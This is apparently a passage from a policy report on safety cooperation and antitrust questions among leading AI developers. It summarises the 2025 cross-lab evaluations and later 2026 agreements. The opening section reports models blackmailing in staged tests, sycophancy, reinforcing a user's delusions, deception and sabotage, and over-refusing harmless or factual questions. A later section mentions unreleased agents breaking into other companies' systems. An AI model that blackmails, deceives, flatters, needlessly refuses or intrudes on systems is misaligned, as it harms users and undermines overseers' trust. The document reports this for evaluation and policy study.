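Bowman and colleagues found no model that was egregiously misaligned, meaning drastically at odds with what its developers intended. But every model behaved worryingly in some of the simulated situations. The table gives some results from both companies.

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with clearly harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped after a simple direct request. Opus 4 resisted more, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious still |
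| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did so in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a staged dilemma | o3 did it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a version modified for them |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused far less but made more false statements |
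| OpenAI | Deception and sabotage in 13 staged tasks, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic also found that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In long conversations, some models, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, first questioned a simulated user's delusions but later encouraged them.

Each company published results that favoured its rival, which it would have left out if it had wanted only to embarrass that rival. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI found that the Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

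The exercise also showed how easily a test can produce misleading results about a rival's product. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised forms, and an automatic grader scored the answers. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as failures. In one case, a simulated landlord asked how to turn away disabled tenants without saying so. Opus 4 explained how to screen all applicants by the same lawful criteria, and the grader counted this as complying. Rerunning the test would have reproduced the error, so a result may be wrong even if a rival can check it.

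Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. They also warned readers against exact comparisons, but firms that agree to publish have to expect journalists to make them anyway. Mint, for example, later summarised the exercise as showing that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers, although OpenAI had found almost no difference between the two companies' models in its deception tests.

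It is hard to say how much the companies learned. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results and had improved its testing tools through the work. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though it valued tests of less familiar behaviour, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders. By the time they published, both companies had released newer models and could point to improvements, OpenAI in GPT-5 and Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.1, so the bad results probably did them less harm than they would have a few months earlier.

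Bowman and colleagues wrote that closely coordinated tests with other developers would be a small part of Anthropic's safety work, because they take a lot of organising and often require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought that publishing the tests for anyone to use could achieve more. OpenAI found the joint tests fairly easy to run but thought that shared software and standards would help next time.

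### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

After the tests but before their publication, Anthropic and OpenAI had a dispute over uses of Claude outside the tests. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, which cites a report in *Wired*.

Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of its terms of service. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, those terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer Anthropic's models or use them to develop competing products. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety.

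OpenAI did not deny using Claude. A spokesperson described the access as a normal way to compare models and improve safety (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI also said Anthropic's decision to revoke access was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

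The dispute was mainly about what OpenAI was entitled to do with the access. Testing a rival's model for safety is hard to separate from assessing it as a competing product, because a company that asks the model a thousand programming questions learns both how safe its code is and how good it is. The company can also use the answers to train its own model.

OpenAI later had similar worries about a customer that had become a competitor. In August 2026 it told SpaceX, which also develops AI models, that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought (now called Grok Build). It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters story, reports that in December the two companies agreed to continue, with stronger protections on how SpaceX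 may use the models and their outputs. So rivals can agree on terms of access when both have enough to gain, even after one has said it would end that access.

### The agreement reported in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a second, more formal arrangement. According to accounts of its article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the companies and their lawyers had worked earlier in the year on a legally binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would keep the other's data. A summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the access excluded unreleased models.

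News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that they were, as did Mint. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that they had quietly dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. South Korea's SBS, in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, reported that one person who knew about the talks could not say whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Both companies declined to comment.

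In early December 2026, there was no public sign that the companies had signed an agreement. The Information reported in its headline that the two "neared" a deal, which is consistent with talks that did not reach one. The companies could have signed without announcing it, but an undisclosed agreement can't reassure customers or put pressure on other developers to join.

SBS reports that on 15 September Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, proposed that competing developers review each other's models before release. OpenAI's Sam Altman instead supported a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside each company.

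### What the terms protect

Neither company has explained the reported terms, so the interpretations below are inferred from the theory. The table also includes joint publication, which was part of the 2025 exercise, but Rai and Mint do not list it among the 2026 terms.

| Term | What it probably protects | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Released models only | Each company's position, especially how good its next model is | Models that a company is still training or uses only internally |
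| Equal access through the API | The models' weights and the methods behind them | Anything the API does not show, such as private reasoning |
| No retention of data | Answers that a rival could use for training | Whether the rival keeps its promise, and how a model's behaviour changes over time |
| Joint publication | Each company from being the only one with bad news | Whatever neither company chose to test |

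An agreement limited to released models is easy to accept because any customer can already buy access to them. A rival that tests these models learns little about the seller's position that it couldn't have found out anyway. The agreement mainly gives the rival permission to test, which matters after the dispute over Claude Code, and perhaps relaxed filters, as in 2025.

But restricting joint tests to released models delays the results. Suppose a flaw costs firm A $2 million for each month that its model is on sale, and A would take six months to find the flaw alone. If firm B starts testing on the day of release and reports the flaw two months later, it saves A $8 million. If B tests early enough to report the flaw before release, it saves A $12 million. But if B also learns things about the unreleased model that cost A $5 million in lost sales, A gains only $7 million and prefers the later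 test. If the flaw also costs the public $3 million a month, choosing the later test leaves A $1 million better off and costs the public $6 million.

The most serious gap in the reported agreement is that it does not cover unreleased models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased, so the agreement would not have covered them even if both companies had already signed it. It also would not shorten the time for which a company can hide its progress. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that time determines whether rivals can restrain each other. OpenAI has since agreed to let the evaluator Apollo Research examine some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it seems more willing to show them to an outside evaluator than to a competitor.

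Equal access is simple to negotiate because neither company has to assess the value of what it shares. It also suits companies whose models are about equally advanced. If one were well ahead, equal access to unreleased models would help the other more, and the leader would probably refuse. This matters less with released models, because the lead is already visible.

Promising not to keep data protects know-how, but the promise is as hard to enforce as B's promise not to copy A's method. It may also weaken a warning from B, because once B deletes the answers A's model gave, B can't prove what it saw if A denies it. B can keep its questions and ask them again, but by then A may have changed the model.

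Joint publication works like quid pro quo sharing. A company unwilling to publish bad results alone may agree if its rival's appear on the same day. Because each company tests the other's models, neither can hide its own failures by running a test many times and showing the best attempt. But each tester could still leave out results, and two companies that expect to test each other again might both soften embarrassing findings. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published favourable results about the other, which could reflect honesty or mutual politeness. Anthropic's harsh findings about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are better evidence that it was candid.

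### The forum, the standards body and the White House accord

Some arrangements cover more than two companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 an agreement for its members to share information voluntarily. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how this works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that shares nothing still receives what the others share. In Kirby's model, whether it does determines whether any company shares.

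Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a body that would set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they want it to operate without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is unclear whether the body exists yet. The three companies were already working together on safety in September, but a launch as late as early 2027 would still be on schedule.

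Common standards would make it harder to disclose results selectively, but only if they specified which tests a company must report as well as how to run them. In 2025 each company chose its own tests, and differences between the tests made the results hard to compare. If every developer had to report the same tests, a missing score would be easy to notice, and unraveling would be more likely.

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of checks:

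1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

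Gan points out that the accord has no penalties, does not require the companies to publish the audits, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, it would therefore not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger by making safety work more effective, but racing labs would respond by speeding up, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit in the cases Gan calculates.

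The accord might do more for disclosure than for speed, though this is again an inference. In Dye's model, a silent firm can pass for one that has no results. A company that has publicly promised an outside audit can't do this as easily, and customers and rivals could reasonably ask why it had published nothing. The company could still answer that the audit contained trade secrets, and without a common audit method it could choose a lenient auditor.

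### What American competition law allows

Companies that want to cooperate more closely have to consider antitrust law. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

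By this test, a simple exchange of safety results would probably be lawful unless it led to one of the forbidden agreements. Exchanging prices or launch dates would be harder to defend, since competitors can use such data to collude. But each case depends on its details, and Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that uncertainty alone can deter companies. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 exercise covered only released models, although commercial secrecy would explain it equally well.

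A joint pause is more dangerous legally than a joint test because it restricts output. Felstead considers the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

| Version | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Little, because the developers have not agreed to anything |
| Contract between developers | Considerable, because they agree to restrict output |
| Shared auditor | Uncertain, because one developer's failed test would still stop the others |
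| Legal requirement | None |

Developers that share an auditor could point out that courts have sometimes allowed rivals to agree on limits to competition when the product could not exist otherwise. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. An independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen that argument.

Slowing down alone is the legally safest private option for a lab, but a weak one. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that in November 2026 both companies cited their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that had not met safety standards. In Gan's model, a single lab that slowed to the pace of the common rule would achieve only 27 per cent of the risk reduction expected if the rule bound every lab.

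OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This promise shows where the legal line may fall between a firm's own decision and an agreement with a competitor. Felstead thinks that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the other project would presumably have to agree to accept help, and the two together might then be restricting output. The charter suggests that the trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but only the other project would know its own position well, and it would have good reason to exaggerate if it wanted OpenAI to stop competing.

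Felstead proposes several changes to the law and its enforcement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Suppose a joint test is worth $20 million to a company, and its lawyers see a 5 per cent chance that a court will find that the test caused $200 million of harm. The company refuses if it faces triple damages, because the expected cost is $30 million, but takes part if it faces only actual damages, which reduce the expected cost to $10 million.

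This law does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to pauses that demonstrably reduce risk, provided they are open, limited in time and subject to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Without new legislation, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Developers could also ask the department for its view of a particular plan before carrying it out.

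Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption along these lines. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year.

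### The argument over a waiver

The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed with it. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow such discussions. Three days after the essay was published, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. He said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and compared this with safety cooperation between airlines.

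The airline comparison only partly supports OpenAI, because the airlines' data-sharing programme includes their regulator, whereas Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to run their standards body without government oversight. Both positions may still be reasonable if they concern different activities. Companies have a good defence under the rule of reason when they compare test results, but may have almost none when they agree to slow down.

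Later in September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower development. According to Felstead, the subscribers would find it hardest to prove an agreement, because courts have held that companies may follow each other's behaviour without conspiring. Public statements might not be enough, but private talks about the pace of development could be better evidence.

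The lawsuit also shows the limits of official guidance. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases, and an exemption passed by Congress could stop them, but guidelines from the two federal agencies would not. Yet most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) welcomed guidance from regulators but opposed a formal exemption. Without an exemption, the companies would still face some risk of private lawsuits, which may be acceptable because it lets outsiders challenge an agreement that goes too far.

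### Whether the leaders would write rules for themselves

An exemption or a private standards body could let the leading companies write rules that suit them. If a standard required tests that cost $20 million for each new model, testing one model would take 0.2 per cent of annual sales at a company that sells $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent at one that sells $100 million. The large companies might support the standard because it is good for safety, because it keeps smaller rivals out, or both. They could also choose tests that their own models already pass. Even if the standard were voluntary, large customers might refuse to buy from a company that did not meet it.

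OpenAI says standards should not automatically become licences or compulsory approval before release. Rai reports that the company wants each government to decide how to use them. Felstead does not want to free AI companies from antitrust scrutiny, and describes several parts of the industry as already concentrated. Under the rule of reason, a court could still strike down a standard that did more to exclude competitors than to improve safety. Felstead also argues that cooperation could help smaller developers if it gave them access to shared computing power and open technical standards.

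These answers depend on whether people outside the leading companies can examine the rules. A court can review a standard only after someone sues, and the case may take years and be more than a small developer can afford. Publishing the standards along with the evidence for each test would let smaller companies object sooner. A government institute could also check whether an expensive requirement finds dangers that a cheaper test would miss. The plan to launch the new body without government oversight makes such checks less certain. Nothing public yet shows who besides the three founders would have a vote.
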